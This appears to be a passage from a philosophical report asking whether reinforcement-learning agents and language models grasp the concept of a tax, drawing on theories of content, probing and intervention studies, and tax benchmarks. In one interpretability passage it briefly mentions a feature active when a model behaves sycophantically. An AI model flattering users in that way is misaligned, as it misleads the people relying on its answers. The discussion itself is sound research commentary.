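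Larger tax systems are harder to imagine without symbols. Searle cites Hernando de Soto's observation that in many poor countries the authorities cannot tax people's land because the owners have no title deeds. Legislatures also create and end taxes by what Searle calls declarations. These are speech acts that make something true by representing it as true, as when a chairman ends a meeting by announcing that it is over. Tieffenbach thinks the argument from declarations is Searle's most persuasive. The argument explains why a council can abolish a tax, but not theft, by declaration. To understand a repeal, a learner has to grasp that the council's words change what people owe, but it does not have to be able to make such declarations itself.

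So the cases of the villagers and the internal state built from bills and refunds show how an agent might represent a tax without having a language. They give no reason to think that the trading agent does, because it lacks not only language but also access to bills, refunds and disapproving neighbours.

### Borrowing a concept from other people

Many people who talk about taxes understand them badly. In 1979 the philosopher Tyler Burge argued that a person can have a concept she only partly understands, or even misunderstands, because she belongs to a linguistic community that uses it.

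Suppose a shopkeeper believes that parking fines are taxes, and a lawyer tells her they are not. She accepts that she was wrong about taxes, rather than replying that she was using the word in her own way. Her response makes sense only if she was thinking about taxes all along.

In a second imaginary country, everyone uses the word "tax" for fines as well. A shopkeeper there has had the same experiences, as far as she could tell, and is just like the first shopkeeper internally. When she says that parking fines are taxes, she is right. So the two women have different beliefs, although the only other difference between them is how the people around them use the word.

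If this is correct, the identical agents from the worlds with the tax office and the thief might also differ in what their states are about. But Burge's argument does not show that the trading agent has the concept of a tax. The argument relies on the shopkeeper sharing a word with other speakers and letting them correct her, and the agent has no such word because it never reads the source code in which "tax" appears. Showing an agent the rate only as a number would not give it the word either.

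A language model is a much better candidate for having the concept of a tax. It learned the word "tax" from text by people writing about taxes, and most shopkeepers also learned about taxes from other people's words rather than from tax law. If the shopkeeper has the concept despite her mistake, occasional mistakes shouldn't mean that the model lacks it. The model has never paid a tax, but a child who has never paid one can still learn what it is by asking her parents.

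However, getting a word from a community may not be enough to make an agent a member of it. The parrot got its word from people too, and Brandom says that its responses mean nothing to the bird, though they can mean something to us. The word "tax" in a printed tax guide refers to taxes, but nobody thinks that the guide has the concept. The shopkeeper, by contrast, intends to use the word as others do when she defers, and she takes the lawyer's correction as a reason to change her mind. Training makes a model's outputs resemble human usage, but that is not obviously the same as intending to follow that usage.

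How a model responds to correction is relevant to whether it has the concept of a tax. Suppose it has said that parking fines are taxes, and a user shows it the legal definition. If it changes only that sentence, it resembles a parrot that has learned a new phrase. If it also stops counting fines in its figure for tax revenue, and explains why a driver can appeal against a fine on the ground that she did nothing wrong, it does much of what a deferring speaker does. We could then credit it with the concept if deference consists in such dispositions, but if deference also requires an intention, we would need to know more about what goes on inside the model.

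### The accounts compared

The table shows whether, on each of these accounts, three systems have the concept of a tax: the trading agent, the agent that subtracts a posted figure from its earnings, and a language model trained on human text.

| Account | Trading agent | Agent shown the rate | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generality, strong version | No. No part of its state stands for the deduction. | No. It can combine the figure only with its own actions. | Unclear. It can write almost any combination, but writing a sentence may not be thinking it. |
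| Generality, weaker versions (Carruthers, Camp) | No. At most it has a concept of what an action yields. | No. It may have a concept of a deduction. | Possibly, if its internal states recombine as its sentences do. |
| Inference (Brandom) | No. It infers nothing about the payment. | No. It infers what it will keep, but not that anyone owes anything. | Doubtful. It can write the right inferences, but it may not be responsible for its claims. |
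| Institutions and language (Searle) | No. It cannot represent a status. | No. It has a figure for the loss and none for a debt. | Possibly. It has the symbols, but it must also represent the duty they express. |
| Institutions without words (Tieffenbach, Hindriks) | No, though its lack of words is not the reason. | No, unless it also comes to represent what people owe. | Possibly. Its command of words does not decide the matter. |
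| Deference (Burge) | No. It shares no word with anyone. | No, if the rate reaches it only as a number. | Yes, if learning from human text and accepting correction are enough. No, if it must also intend to follow other speakers. |

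## What an internal state represents, and what probes and interventions can show

On several accounts of concepts, whether a system has a concept depends on its internal states, such as whether it has one that represents a debt as well as one that represents a loss. To check this, we need to know what makes a state represent one thing rather than another, and how an experiment could show which it represents.

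### The frog and the fly

When a fly passes a frog, a state of the frog's visual system triggers it to flick out its tongue and swallow the fly. The same state occurs when an experimenter throws a small dark pellet past the frog, and the frog swallows that too. Philosophers have long disagreed about what this state means. If it means "fly", the frog was wrong about the pellet. If it means "small dark moving thing", the frog was right about the pellet but unlucky that it wasn't food. If it means "food", the frog was wrong about the pellet but would have been right about an edible beetle. Most small dark moving things around the pond are flies, and flies are food, so the frog's ordinary behaviour fits all three answers.

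The trading agent's estimate of 7 raises the same problem, because "there is a tax on trading", "3 coins have gone" and "trading is worth 7" are all true as long as customers pay 10 coins and the tax office takes 3.

### Causes and functions

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) finds two ideas behind most theories of mental content. One is that what a state represents depends on the information it carries, meaning what it correlates with. The other is that what a state represents depends on its use, meaning the behaviour it produces.

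A simple version of the first idea is that a state represents whatever normally causes it. But each state has a chain of causes. The frog's state is caused by a fly, by the fly's dark outline and by a pattern of light on the retina. The causes of the trading agent's estimate include a legislature's vote, a line of code, the removal of 3 coins and the arrival of 7. So the tax is a cause of the estimate, but this version gives no reason to pick it over the others.

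It also makes error hard to explain. If pellets cause the frog's state as reliably as flies do, the state seems to mean "fly or pellet", so the frog is never wrong.

According to *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), the philosopher Fred Dretske held that a state can carry the information that something is true only if it is true. Smoke, for example, carries the information that there is a fire only when there is one. But a state can represent a fly when no fly is there, so representing must involve more than carrying information in Dretske's sense.

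Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander appeal instead to what a state is for. A heart pumps blood and also makes a noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping is why animals with hearts survived. Frogs likewise inherited their fly-catching state because it helped their ancestors to eat. Harding (2023) points out in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* that Neander emphasises the part of a system that produces a representation and Millikan the part that consumes it. The frog's visual system does its job when it responds to small dark moving things, so for Neander the state represents those things. The rest of the frog benefits only if what it swallows is nourishing, so for Millikan the state represents food.

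In the trading agent, learning takes the place of evolution. The update rule, which produces the estimate, moves it towards past rewards. The policy, which consumes the estimate, does well only if the next trade brings in about that much. Just after the deduction rises from 3 coins to 7, the estimate is still 7 coins, which is a fair record of past trades but 4 coins too high for the next one. Whether the estimate is about past rewards or the next one, it isn't about a tax, since the update rule and the policy would work just as well if a thief took the coins.

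The programmer built the agent to study taxes, but that purpose does not give the agent's estimate the function of tracking them. A nurse may buy a thermometer to detect infections, but it still measures temperature, and she infers the infection herself, just as the programmer infers the tax.

### What explains success

The philosopher Nicholas Shea holds that a system's internal states represent when they stand in relations to the world that the system can exploit, such as correlations, and interact in ways that help it perform a task. Harding describes Shea's 2018 version of this view, varitel semantics, on which a component represents something if the information it carries helps explain how the system performs a task that selection or learning has made robust.

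The trading agent's task is to collect coins. We can find out which correlation explains its success by varying the candidates separately. If customers start paying 14 coins and the deduction rises to 7, "3 coins have gone" is false, but the agent is still right to trade, because a trade still yields 7. If the deduction stays at 3 but customers pay only 6, "3 coins have gone" is true, but a trade yields only 3, so the agent does badly until its estimate falls. Its success depends on whether trading yields about 7 coins, not on the size of the deduction or who takes it.

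The agent's internal state could still represent either "7 coins" or "7 units of reward", because its reward is the number of coins it keeps. It is even harder to tell whether the frog's internal state represents flies or food, because its ancestors survived by catching flies and by catching food, and both explanations are true. But none of the remaining candidates for what the agent's state represents involves a tax.

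### Identical agents with different histories

Burge's two shopkeepers illustrate externalism, the view that content depends partly on things outside the system. Chalmers recounts Hilary Putnam's example of Twin Earth, where a liquid that looks and tastes like water has a different chemical composition, XYZ. When someone on Earth says "water", she refers to H₂O, while her twin, who is in the same internal state, refers to XYZ.

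If two trading agents are identical but one was trained with the tax office and the other with the thief, an externalist could likewise say that the first agent's estimate is about taxed trades and the second's is about robbed trades.

One problem for the externalist is that the difference in content does not help us predict behaviour, and nobody could discover it by examining the agents. The externalist also has to accept that an estimate can be wrong without leading to any failure. If we move the first agent to the thief's world, its estimate may become wrong about the kind of trade it is making, but the agent still gets the 7 coins it expected and still does best by trading.

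Anyone who says the tax is part of the estimate's content has to explain why other parts of the agent's history are not. The coins came from a mint, but nobody thinks the estimate is about the mint. Speakers use "water" for a particular kind of stuff, whatever its composition turns out to be, but the trading agent has no state that picks out the deduction in a similar way. So even if externalism is true and the two estimates differ in content, it doesn't follow that either is about a tax.

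Chalmers suggests that people interpreting AI systems could consider the environment where they know it, or use only "narrow" content, which depends only on internal states. Another option is to replace "water" with a description such as "the clear liquid around here". The description "what trading yields around here" would work for both trading agents, and it is all we need to predict what they will choose.

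### Information, use and error

Harding wanted to turn philosophical ideas about representation into something researchers could test. In one of her examples, the language model BERT might wrongly judge "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. A researcher could suggest that BERT mistook "waltzes" for a verb. To test this, the researcher needs to know what it means for BERT to represent a word as a verb, and to do so wrongly.

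Harding gives three conditions for a pattern of internal activity to represent a property. The pattern must carry *information* about the property, the system must *use* that information in its task, and *misrepresentation* must be possible, at least in principle. These conditions match the definition of a representation used from the start of this report.

She regards these as building blocks for a theory, since philosophers disagree about the details. The third is the most disputed. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves it out, and *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) calls it redundant for its own purposes. Chalmers thinks it is more a test that any good theory of content should pass than a way of determining content.

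The trading agent's estimate meets all three conditions for representing the yield of trading, but only the first for representing the tax. If customers always pay 10 coins, an observer can work out the deduction from a settled estimate. But the policy doesn't use the estimate to work out the deduction, and no case would count as the estimate being wrong about the tax but right about the yield.

### Concepts and whole propositions

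A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property off a network's internal activity. If a probe shows that something to do with tax is active inside an agent, we still don't know whether the agent represents that a trade is taxed or that it isn't. Chalmers makes this point with "Kill humans" and "Don't kill humans", which use the same concepts. He also distinguishes a proposition from the system's attitude to it. An agent that expects a tax to rise is very different from one whose goal is for the tax to rise.

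He therefore separates conceptual interpretability, which finds the concepts a system uses, from propositional interpretability, which finds what it believes, wants or supposes. To avoid arguments about whether machines have minds, he allows for "generalized" attitudes that don't require a mind. In that sense, a thermostat can represent that the temperature is 60 degrees, and the trading agent can represent that trading yields 7 coins.

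Current methods are better at finding concepts. Chalmers discusses Templeton and colleagues (2024), who broke down the internal activity of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet into millions of features. One feature responded to text and pictures about the Golden Gate Bridge, though other bridges could activate it too. When the researchers amplified it, the model talked about the Golden Gate Bridge constantly. Another feature was active when the model was sycophantic, but Chalmers points out that one can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy. Similarly, a feature that is active whenever an agent reduces its tax bill need not be a concept of tax.

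Researchers have used probes to decode whole propositions. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network to play the board game Othello, then used probes to decode claims such as "there is a black tile on e4" from its activity. When they changed the activity to indicate a white tile, the network made moves consistent with a white tile there. Feng and colleagues (2024) used separate probes for names and countries, and another to detect which name went with which country. Together, these let them decode propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy". A similar method for taxes would have to show that the agent's activity links a 30% rate to trading rather than fishing.

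### Reading a tax rate from an agent

Suppose a signpost shows the current tax rate on trading, and an agent with a small neural network sees it before each round, along with the gross earnings from a trade. Write *t* for the rate and *g* for the earnings. The first layer of the network has two units, whose weights the programmer chose at random and never trained:

h₁ = 2t + g  and  h₂ = t − g.

A researcher trains a probe on these two units, and it learns the formula

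t = (h₁ + h₂) / 3.

When the rate is 30% and a trade earns 10 coins, h₁ is 10.6 and h₂ is −9.7. Their sum is 0.9, and a third of that is 0.3, so the probe recovers the rate exactly.

This result is nearly trivial, because the network received the rate as a number and the first layer preserved it. A probe on the signpost itself would do just as well, and the agent might ignore the rate when choosing what to do.

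Researchers can make such results more informative by comparing the probe with a baseline probe that sees only the raw input, or by using a control task. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) use a control task for language models in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*. They give each word a random label, train a second probe to predict these labels, and subtract its score from the real probe's. This discounts whatever the probe could achieve by memorising a label for each word.

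It also helps to probe for a quantity the agent was not shown, such as the tax due on a trade, which is *t* × *g* coins. A linear probe on the input cannot multiply, so it cannot recover this amount exactly when both *t* and *g* vary. If a linear probe could recover it from a deeper layer of the trained agent, but not from an untrained copy, the agent would probably have learned to calculate it.

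Even then, the agent might not use the result. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) trained a skin cancer image classifier on pictures without an artificial mark that looked like a microscope lens. They then tested it on sets of pictures in which the mark's correlation with melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. The importance that a linear probe assigned to the mark rose too, reaching 12% of the total for all the properties tested. But the classifier could not have learned to rely on a mark it had never seen in training. Rane and colleagues were promoting a rival method, which gave the mark less than 1%, but the probe's error is clear from the design. If high taxes always coincided with rain in the test data, a probe for rain could likewise succeed by picking up the tax rate.

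### Overwriting the rate

A researcher can test whether the agent uses the rate by changing its internal state. Suppose training has adjusted the later layers so that the agent trades when the rate is below 60% and rests when it is above. The signpost shows 30%, and a trade earns 10 coins. The researcher adds 0.8 to h₁ and 0.4 to h₂, giving them the values they would have had at 70%. If the agent now rests, the change to h₁ and h₂ must be the cause, because the signpost and the actual tax have stayed the same.

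A single change of behaviour is fairly weak evidence, since a clumsy edit might disrupt the agent in some other way. The researcher should also try other values. At 50% a trade would leave 5 coins, so the agent should keep trading, and at 65% it would leave 3.5, so it should rest. If the agent switches at about 60%, as it does with real signposts, and random edits of the same size don't have this effect, the agent is probably using the state as a measure of the rate. The state can also misrepresent the rate, as it does when the researcher overwrites it. The state then meets all three of Harding's conditions for representing the posted rate.

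Adding 0.6 to both units would also make the probe read 70%, but the two values would then correspond to earnings of 9.8 coins instead of 10. That difference is tiny, but in a network with thousands of units, an edit that produces the desired probe reading may also change many other things.

The researcher should also check how far the effects of an edit spread. If the signpost covers fishing as well as trading, an edit to the rate should affect both. Chalmers describes how Meng and colleagues (2022) edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But such edits are fragile. For example, a prompt beginning "Rome has a tower called" did not produce "the Eiffel Tower".

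### A fee of the same size

Now suppose a licensing body replaces the tax office and charges 30% of earnings to inspect the trader's scales, and the inspection doesn't affect what the trader earns. If the signpost shows only the number, the agent receives the same inputs and rewards as before, so the probe and the intervention must give the same results. The researcher called her probe a "tax probe" because she had tested it only on taxes, but it also reads 30% when there is no tax.

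Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that if the honest answers in a test are also more formal, a feature that separates them from the dishonest ones may represent formality rather than honesty. How a feature is labelled therefore depends on which cases the researcher compared. Comparing taxes with fees might distinguish "tax" from "charge", which comparing taxed with untaxed trades cannot do.

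That comparison is informative only if the agent has some information that distinguishes a tax from a fee. Suppose the signpost shows a crown next to a tax and a pair of scales next to a fee. The table lists what the researcher could then conclude.

| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The probe reads the posted tax rate | The rate can be read from the agent's internal activity | Whether the agent uses it |
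| Overwriting 30% with 70% makes the agent rest | This activity affects the agent's choice in the situations tested | Whether the agent has other routes to the same choice, and whether the activity is about a tax |
| The same probe and edit also work for the fee | The agent has a state for the rate of a charge | Whether it distinguishes taxes from fees somewhere else |
| The probe and edit work for the tax but not for the fee | The agent processes the two notices differently | Whether it distinguishes taxes from fees or only crowns from scales |

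The researcher could test the last possibility by having a gang put up a signpost with a crown on it and giving the agent separate evidence that the gang is not the tax office.

### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Joshi and colleagues want researchers to match their claims to their evidence, using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions. The lowest rung is association, such as whether the agent tends to rest when a certain state is high. The next is intervention, such as whether raising the state causes the agent to rest. The highest is the counterfactual, which concerns a particular past case, such as whether an agent that rested last Tuesday with the state at 70% would have traded had the state been at 30%.

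Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on a higher one. Probes give evidence about associations, and editing a network's activity gives evidence about interventions. For a counterfactual, the researcher must also decide what to hold fixed. In a small program, she could rerun Tuesday's round with the state set to 30%. But if the agent had also stored the rate somewhere else, she would have to decide whether to change that copy too, and the result could depend on her choice.

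A second copy would also make it harder to claim that one state is *the* mechanism. If editing one state makes the agent rest, the edit is sufficient to change its behaviour in that situation. But the agent might not need that state, because it could use the other copy to trade or rest correctly.

### An audit of published claims

Joshi and colleagues also ran a pilot study of how well researchers follow this rule. They collected 186 claims from 50 papers on the internal workings of models and rated each claim once for its evidence and once for its wording. Of the 185 claims with valid scores, 99 (53.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 44% to 63%) had wording that could be read as stronger than the evidence. The wording was one rung too high for 76 claims and two rungs too high for 23. In a typical one-rung gap, researchers edited some components and then described them as "the circuit"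 for a behaviour.

The figure depends heavily on how ordinary scientific language is read. When the researchers excluded 12 claims whose wording might be only a convention, the share fell to 47.0%. They also rated "may encode" as if it were "encodes", because they wanted to measure how a reader could misunderstand a claim, not what its authors meant. They warn against using the result as evidence that the papers' findings are unreliable.

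Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, made the main ratings with some human oversight. Seven language models, including Opus 4.5, then rated the same claims from a fixed prompt. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.66 for the strength of the evidence and 0.56 for the strength of the wording, which was below the threshold of 0.6 set in advance. It was 0.11 for the raters' confidence in their answers. The share of claims with a gap ranged from 34.4% for one model to 65.6% for another. Opus 4.5 found gaps in 41.9% of claims when it used the fixed prompt.

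The paper also uses "encodes" inconsistently. Its instructions to raters treat the word as a counterfactual claim, but its closing checklist for researchers treats it as a claim about association. Under the checklist, a researcher who has only a probe result could fairly write that an agent "encodes the tax rate", but raters following the instructions would judge her claim two rungs too high. So the audit is reasonable evidence that the field's wording is often ambiguous, but weak evidence about how often researchers overstate their results.

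### The pragmatic reply

Some researchers think interpretability can do without these distinctions. Joshi and colleagues discuss a proposal by Nanda and colleagues (2025) to judge methods by how well they do on practical test tasks that bear on an ultimate goal. An economist could use the probe on the signpost agent to predict when simulated traders will rest. If the predictions are good, it may not matter to her whether the state represents a tax, a fee or a charge in general.

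Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task is useful only if it carries over to other situations, and that probes often fail when the data change. To know whether a method will carry over, researchers need to rule out other explanations of its success.

If the economist's traders move to a market with fees, for example, she will need to know whether the probe detected charges in general or only the crown on the signpost. Good predictions about taxed traders don't answer this question, though the pragmatists are right that she can often postpone it.

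### Plans inside a model-free agent

A study of the puzzle game Sokoban shows that stronger claims about an agent's internal states can be justified. The player pushes boxes onto targets on a grid but cannot pull them, so a careless move can make the puzzle impossible. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had learned the game over 250 million steps. Its training was model-free, like the trading agent's. They wanted to know whether it nevertheless planned, which they defined as forming possible sequences of actions, evaluating them by their predicted consequences, and being guided by them.

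The researchers guessed that the agent would represent two things about each square of the 8-by-8 grid: the direction from which it would next step onto the square, and the direction in which it would next push a box off it, with "never" as a possible value for each. They trained linear probes on 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000 others. The probes did much better than baseline probes that saw only the board. Because the agent's future moves are not shown on the board, these results are much more informative than reading a tax rate that was posted on the signpost.

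The researchers then tried to change the agent's plans. They designed levels with a short route and a long one. In 200 levels the agent had to choose its own route, and in another 200 it had to choose a route for a box. Normally it chose the short route. They edited its internal activity to mark squares on the short route as "never" and to point it towards the long one. For comparison, they made edits of similar size using random probes. The table shows how often the agent solved the level by the long route after an edit to each of its three layers.

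| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random probe | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random probe | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Each figure is an average over five probes. Results for random probes varied widely, with standard deviations above 30 percentage points for the agent's route, so the exact size of the trained probes' advantage is uncertain. Edits to the box's route in the first layer were only moderately successful. Still, the trained probes did better than the random ones in every comparison, and the edits changed the agent's behaviour over many moves, as a change of plan would.

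Other evidence fits this explanation. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the plans they read from its activity became more accurate. During training, the agent began to benefit from extra time at about the point when the probes could read its plans reliably. The evidence that it evaluates plans is weaker, because it comes mainly from examples in which the agent seemed to start on one route, find a problem and switch to another.

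Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, later worked out part of the mechanism in a Sokoban network that also had model-free training. They found that particular channels store future moves and the connections between these channels encode how each move changes a position. The network had therefore learned part of a model of the game. It extends plans forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and can remove the last few steps of a plan that isn't working. "Model-free" describes how an agent was trained, so it doesn't rule out a model inside the trained network.

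A similar study could look for plans about taxes. The workers in the AI Economist simulations see the current rates, but not the tax they will owe at the end of the year, which depends on houses they haven't built yet. Researchers could probe a worker's internal state for that future bill and compare the probe's accuracy with that of a probe on the raw input. They could then change the internal state to encode a higher bill and see whether the worker builds less. If this worked, it would show that the worker anticipates a payment and plans around it. To support the further claim that it represents the payment as a tax, the researchers would also have to give the workers evidence that distinguishes a tax from a gang's demand, and find an internal state that depends on the difference.

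## Knowing what a tax is

A worker that anticipated its year-end tax bill and built fewer houses because of it would know something useful, but might not know what a tax is. A person can know how to act under a tax, know that a particular payment is a tax, or know what a tax is, and having one of these doesn't guarantee having the others.

### Acting, recognising and understanding

Suppose a town taxes market sales on Fridays only. One stallholder has noticed that she takes home less on Fridays, so she stays home on those days. She knows how to do well under the tax, although she thinks she takes home less because her customers spend less. Her neighbour has read the notice at the gate and knows that the 3 coins he hands over are a tax. A retired judge who has never visited the market knows what a tax is and can explain how it differs from a fee or a theft.

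The neighbour needs some of the judge's knowledge, because he could hardly know that a payment was a tax if he had no idea what taxes were. He doesn't need much, since a child can learn that part of a toy's price is tax while knowing little else about taxes.

The trading agent resembles the first stallholder. It knows how to act under a tax in a limited sense, but it would act the same way if a thief took the same amount. The words "under a tax" therefore describe the agent's circumstances rather than anything it knows.

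A right answer reached by luck also isn't knowledge. Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, describe a program that calculates tax. The law exempts $2,000 of income for the taxpayer and $2,000 for each dependent. Alice supports her father, Bob, so her exemptions come to $4,000. The program also gets $4,000, but it counts Bob twice and leaves out Alice. Someone who checked only the total would conclude that the program had applied the rule. When Xiao and Cai removed the duplicate, the total fell to $2,000.

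### Information that stays out of reasoning

The first stallholder's mind must store something about Fridays, and philosophers have asked whether states like this are beliefs. In *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* (1978), Stephen Stich argued that many states that store information and guide what we do are not beliefs. He called them subdoxastic, meaning below the level of belief.

Stich's main example is grammar. English speakers say "a big red ball" and find "a red big ball" wrong, so their minds presumably store something about the order of adjectives, but most of them cannot state the rule. Stich thought beliefs differ from such subdoxastic states in two ways. People can usually become aware of what they believe and say it. Beliefs also combine freely with other beliefs to produce new ones, whereas subdoxastic states feed into only a few processes, such as understanding speech.

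He illustrates the second difference with a person who believes that if a certain grammatical rule is correct, the linguist Noam Chomsky is badly mistaken. If she reads the rule in a textbook and believes it, she will probably conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. If the rule is stored only in the part of her mind that processes language, she won't draw that conclusion, even though she uses the rule whenever she speaks.

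The trading agent's estimate of 3 coins looks subdoxastic on both counts, since the agent cannot state it and uses it only to choose between trading and resting. Evans's rat, whose aversion serves only one project, is a similar case. But the word can mislead when we apply it to such a simple agent. It might suggest that the estimate is cut off from the agent's beliefs, as a speaker's grammar is cut off from hers, even though the trading agent has no beliefs.

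We might say that a speaker tacitly knows a rule of grammar because the stored rule is about grammar. The agent's estimate is about what trading yields. So even if the estimate is a subdoxastic state, it is not tacit knowledge of a tax, or even of the learned cost, which the agent does not store.

Stich's distinction is more useful for a system with separate parts. A robot stallholder might have a language model that talks to customers and a reward learner that controls when the stall opens. The reward learner has learned to keep the stall shut on Fridays. The language model has the information that the landlord lowers the rent for anyone whose Friday takings have fallen, but it has no access to the learner's estimates, so the robot never asks for the reduction. The robot therefore has information about its takings that guides its behaviour but is not available to the rest of its reasoning.

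Isolation can also be partial. The model-based agent that walks to market uses its estimate for trading to work out the value of the walk, a small inference that the trading agent cannot make.

### Models that can define a concept and not use it

By contrast, a language model can explain what a tax is but may never have changed its behaviour because of one. If the retired judge gave the same explanation, we would not doubt that he knew what a tax was. It is less clear that we should conclude the same about the model.

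Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that a correct definition is not enough to show that a model understands a concept. When a person defines a haiku correctly, we assume she can also recognise one, because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will give the wrong definition and write the wrong poems, so a few questions are enough to expose her mistake. If a model can go wrong in ways that no person does, it might pass the same questions without understanding the concept. The researchers call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages said to have been built to impress Catherine the Great.

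Researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. The researchers then tested each model on the concepts it had defined correctly, asking it to say whether an example fitted the concept, produce its own example, and edit an example so that it did or did not fit.

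The models failed about 40% of the time both when producing examples and when editing them. In classification, they answered roughly 28% of the questions wrong. The published failure rate for classification is 0.55 because guessing would get half the answers wrong, and the researchers doubled the error rate so that 1 would equal guessing.

In a further test, the models produced an example and then judged it in a separate conversation. If a model had a consistent but mistaken idea of slant rhyme, it should accept its own bad examples. GPT-4o was inconsistent about 32% of the time and o3-mini less than 2%, with an average of about 11% across the models. So some of the models were not applying the same mistaken idea of the concept every time.

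These results come from models that are now several generations old, and none of the concepts involved tax. The researchers did not publish human scores on the same tasks. They gave examples of mistakes that they thought nobody who understood the concept would make. These examples are convincing for a rhyme scheme, but less so for the psychology questions, where models had to find biases in posts from a Reddit forum and experts decided the right answers. A person who understood the sunk cost fallacy could reasonably disagree with the experts about some of those posts.

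### How well models calculate taxes

*TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, July 2025) tested whether models can apply tax law by giving them all the information needed for 51 fairly simple US tax returns for 2024. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 32.35% of the returns without an error, though it got 81.22% of the individual lines right. An error on one line can make every line that depends on it wrong.

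In *Law And Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on tax returns for 2025. They also had models turn the tax forms into a computer program, which then calculated the returns. The table shows the share of returns with no errors.

| Method | GPT-6 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Model calculates the return unaided | 38% | 40% |
| Model calculates it with web search | 66% | 64% |
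| Model writes a program in one attempt | 95% | 52.5% |
| Model writes a program and revises it after test runs | 100% | 95% |

The percentages need some caution because the rows may not cover the same returns. Han and colleagues say they used 51 returns, but 38% would be 19 out of 50 and 95% would be 38 out of 40.

Without web search, the newer models did only slightly better than Gemini 2.5 Pro had, but they were tested on a different tax year. The older models were trained on data from 2025 and could have seen the complete rules for 2024. A model might not have seen the new rules for 2025, such as the $40,000 cap on the deduction for state and local taxes. Web search raised both scores by more than 20 percentage points, which suggests many of the failures were due to missing facts about that year's law.

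*TaxLab*, from DAPLab at Columbia University, is closer to an accountant's job. In its 55 invented cases for 2025, the model can read official guidance and edit a workbook, but has to ask a simulated taxpayer for some of the facts. Claude Opus 5.5 filled in every checked field correctly in 64.0% of cases. Claude Fable 5.1 got the return's final result right in 81.8% of cases. Opus 5.5's mistakes were concentrated in a few topics, and its error rate on the deduction for medical and dental costs was 5.2 times its average.

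Research into corporate tax is harder to mark because an answer can be partly right. In Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench*, updated in September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest overall score, 77.64%. The best score for calculations was 87.97%, but no model scored above 74% for preparing filings or for working out which rules and rulings applied.

Some apparent mistakes come from errors in the test. Xiao and Cai found that the scoring program for one set of 96 tax questions deleted decimal points, so it read an answer of $259,487.13 as almost $26 million and marked it wrong. Correcting this and a related fault raised the scores of three models by more than 80 percentage points each, though their answers had not changed. In another test, 27 of the 300 official answers were wrong because a program had not replaced negative amounts with zero as instructed.

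### What a wrong answer shows

These failures might seem to support a simple argument:

1. Anyone who has the concept of a tax can apply it to ordinary cases.
2. Some models define a tax correctly but make mistakes in ordinary cases.
3. So those models do not have the concept.

The usual reply is that people also misapply concepts they have. Accountants make mistakes on tax returns, and Burge's shopkeeper thinks about taxes though she wrongly counts parking fines as taxes. The first premise is therefore false if it means that a person who has the concept never misapplies it. It could mean only that such a person usually gets clear cases right, but then a few mistakes are not enough to show that a model lacks the concept.

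Mancoridis and colleagues answer this by looking at whether the mistakes fit together, rather than how many there are. The shopkeeper who thinks that fines are taxes will include them when she adds up what she paid in tax, and she will be surprised that a driver can avoid a fine by proving he parked legally. One false belief explains both her total and her surprise. If a model defined taxes in a way that excluded fines, counted a parking fine as a tax in its next answer and then denied having any reason to do so, no single misunderstanding would explain its answers.

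People are not always consistent either. A driver may call a road toll a tax when he complains about it and a fee when he explains why foreigners should pay it too. Mancoridis and colleagues assume that human misunderstandings are few and orderly, which is plausible for concepts that schools teach and examine, but they do not measure it. Inconsistency is a better sign of a missing concept than error is, but an agent's inconsistency should therefore be compared with that of people who have answered the same questions.

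Most mistakes on tax returns are more ordinary. Claude Opus 4, one of the models that Bock and colleagues tested, had to calculate the tax on $26,000 for a head of household. It took 10% of the first $16,550 and 12% of the remaining $9,450, and got $2,789. The correct answer was $2,792, because anyone with less than $100,000 of taxable income has to use a table, which gives one figure for all incomes from $26,000 up to $26,050. A person who made this mistake would have ignored an instruction, but she would plainly understand how an income tax with brackets works, perhaps better than someone who found the right number in the table.

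Calculating a return is a poor test of knowing what a tax is. The retired judge may be from Portugal and unable to fill in an American tax form, yet still know what a tax is. Bock and colleagues checked their answers with a conventional tax program, which gets all 51 returns right, but nobody thinks the program knows what a tax is.

A better test would adapt the tasks used for haiku and slant rhyme. After defining a tax, a model could sort payments to a tax office, a court, a licensing body and a thief. It could then rewrite the inspection fee as a tax, for example by keeping the charge and abolishing the inspection. In a new conversation, it could judge its own examples. The cases should be clear and require no arithmetic or knowledge of a particular country's law, and people should take the test too. If the model matched people in accuracy and consistency, we would have about as much reason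 to credit it with knowing what a tax is as we would a person who gave similar answers. Some reasons for doubt would remain, including Brandom's question of whether a model can be responsible for its claims.

### Naming a wall and walking into it

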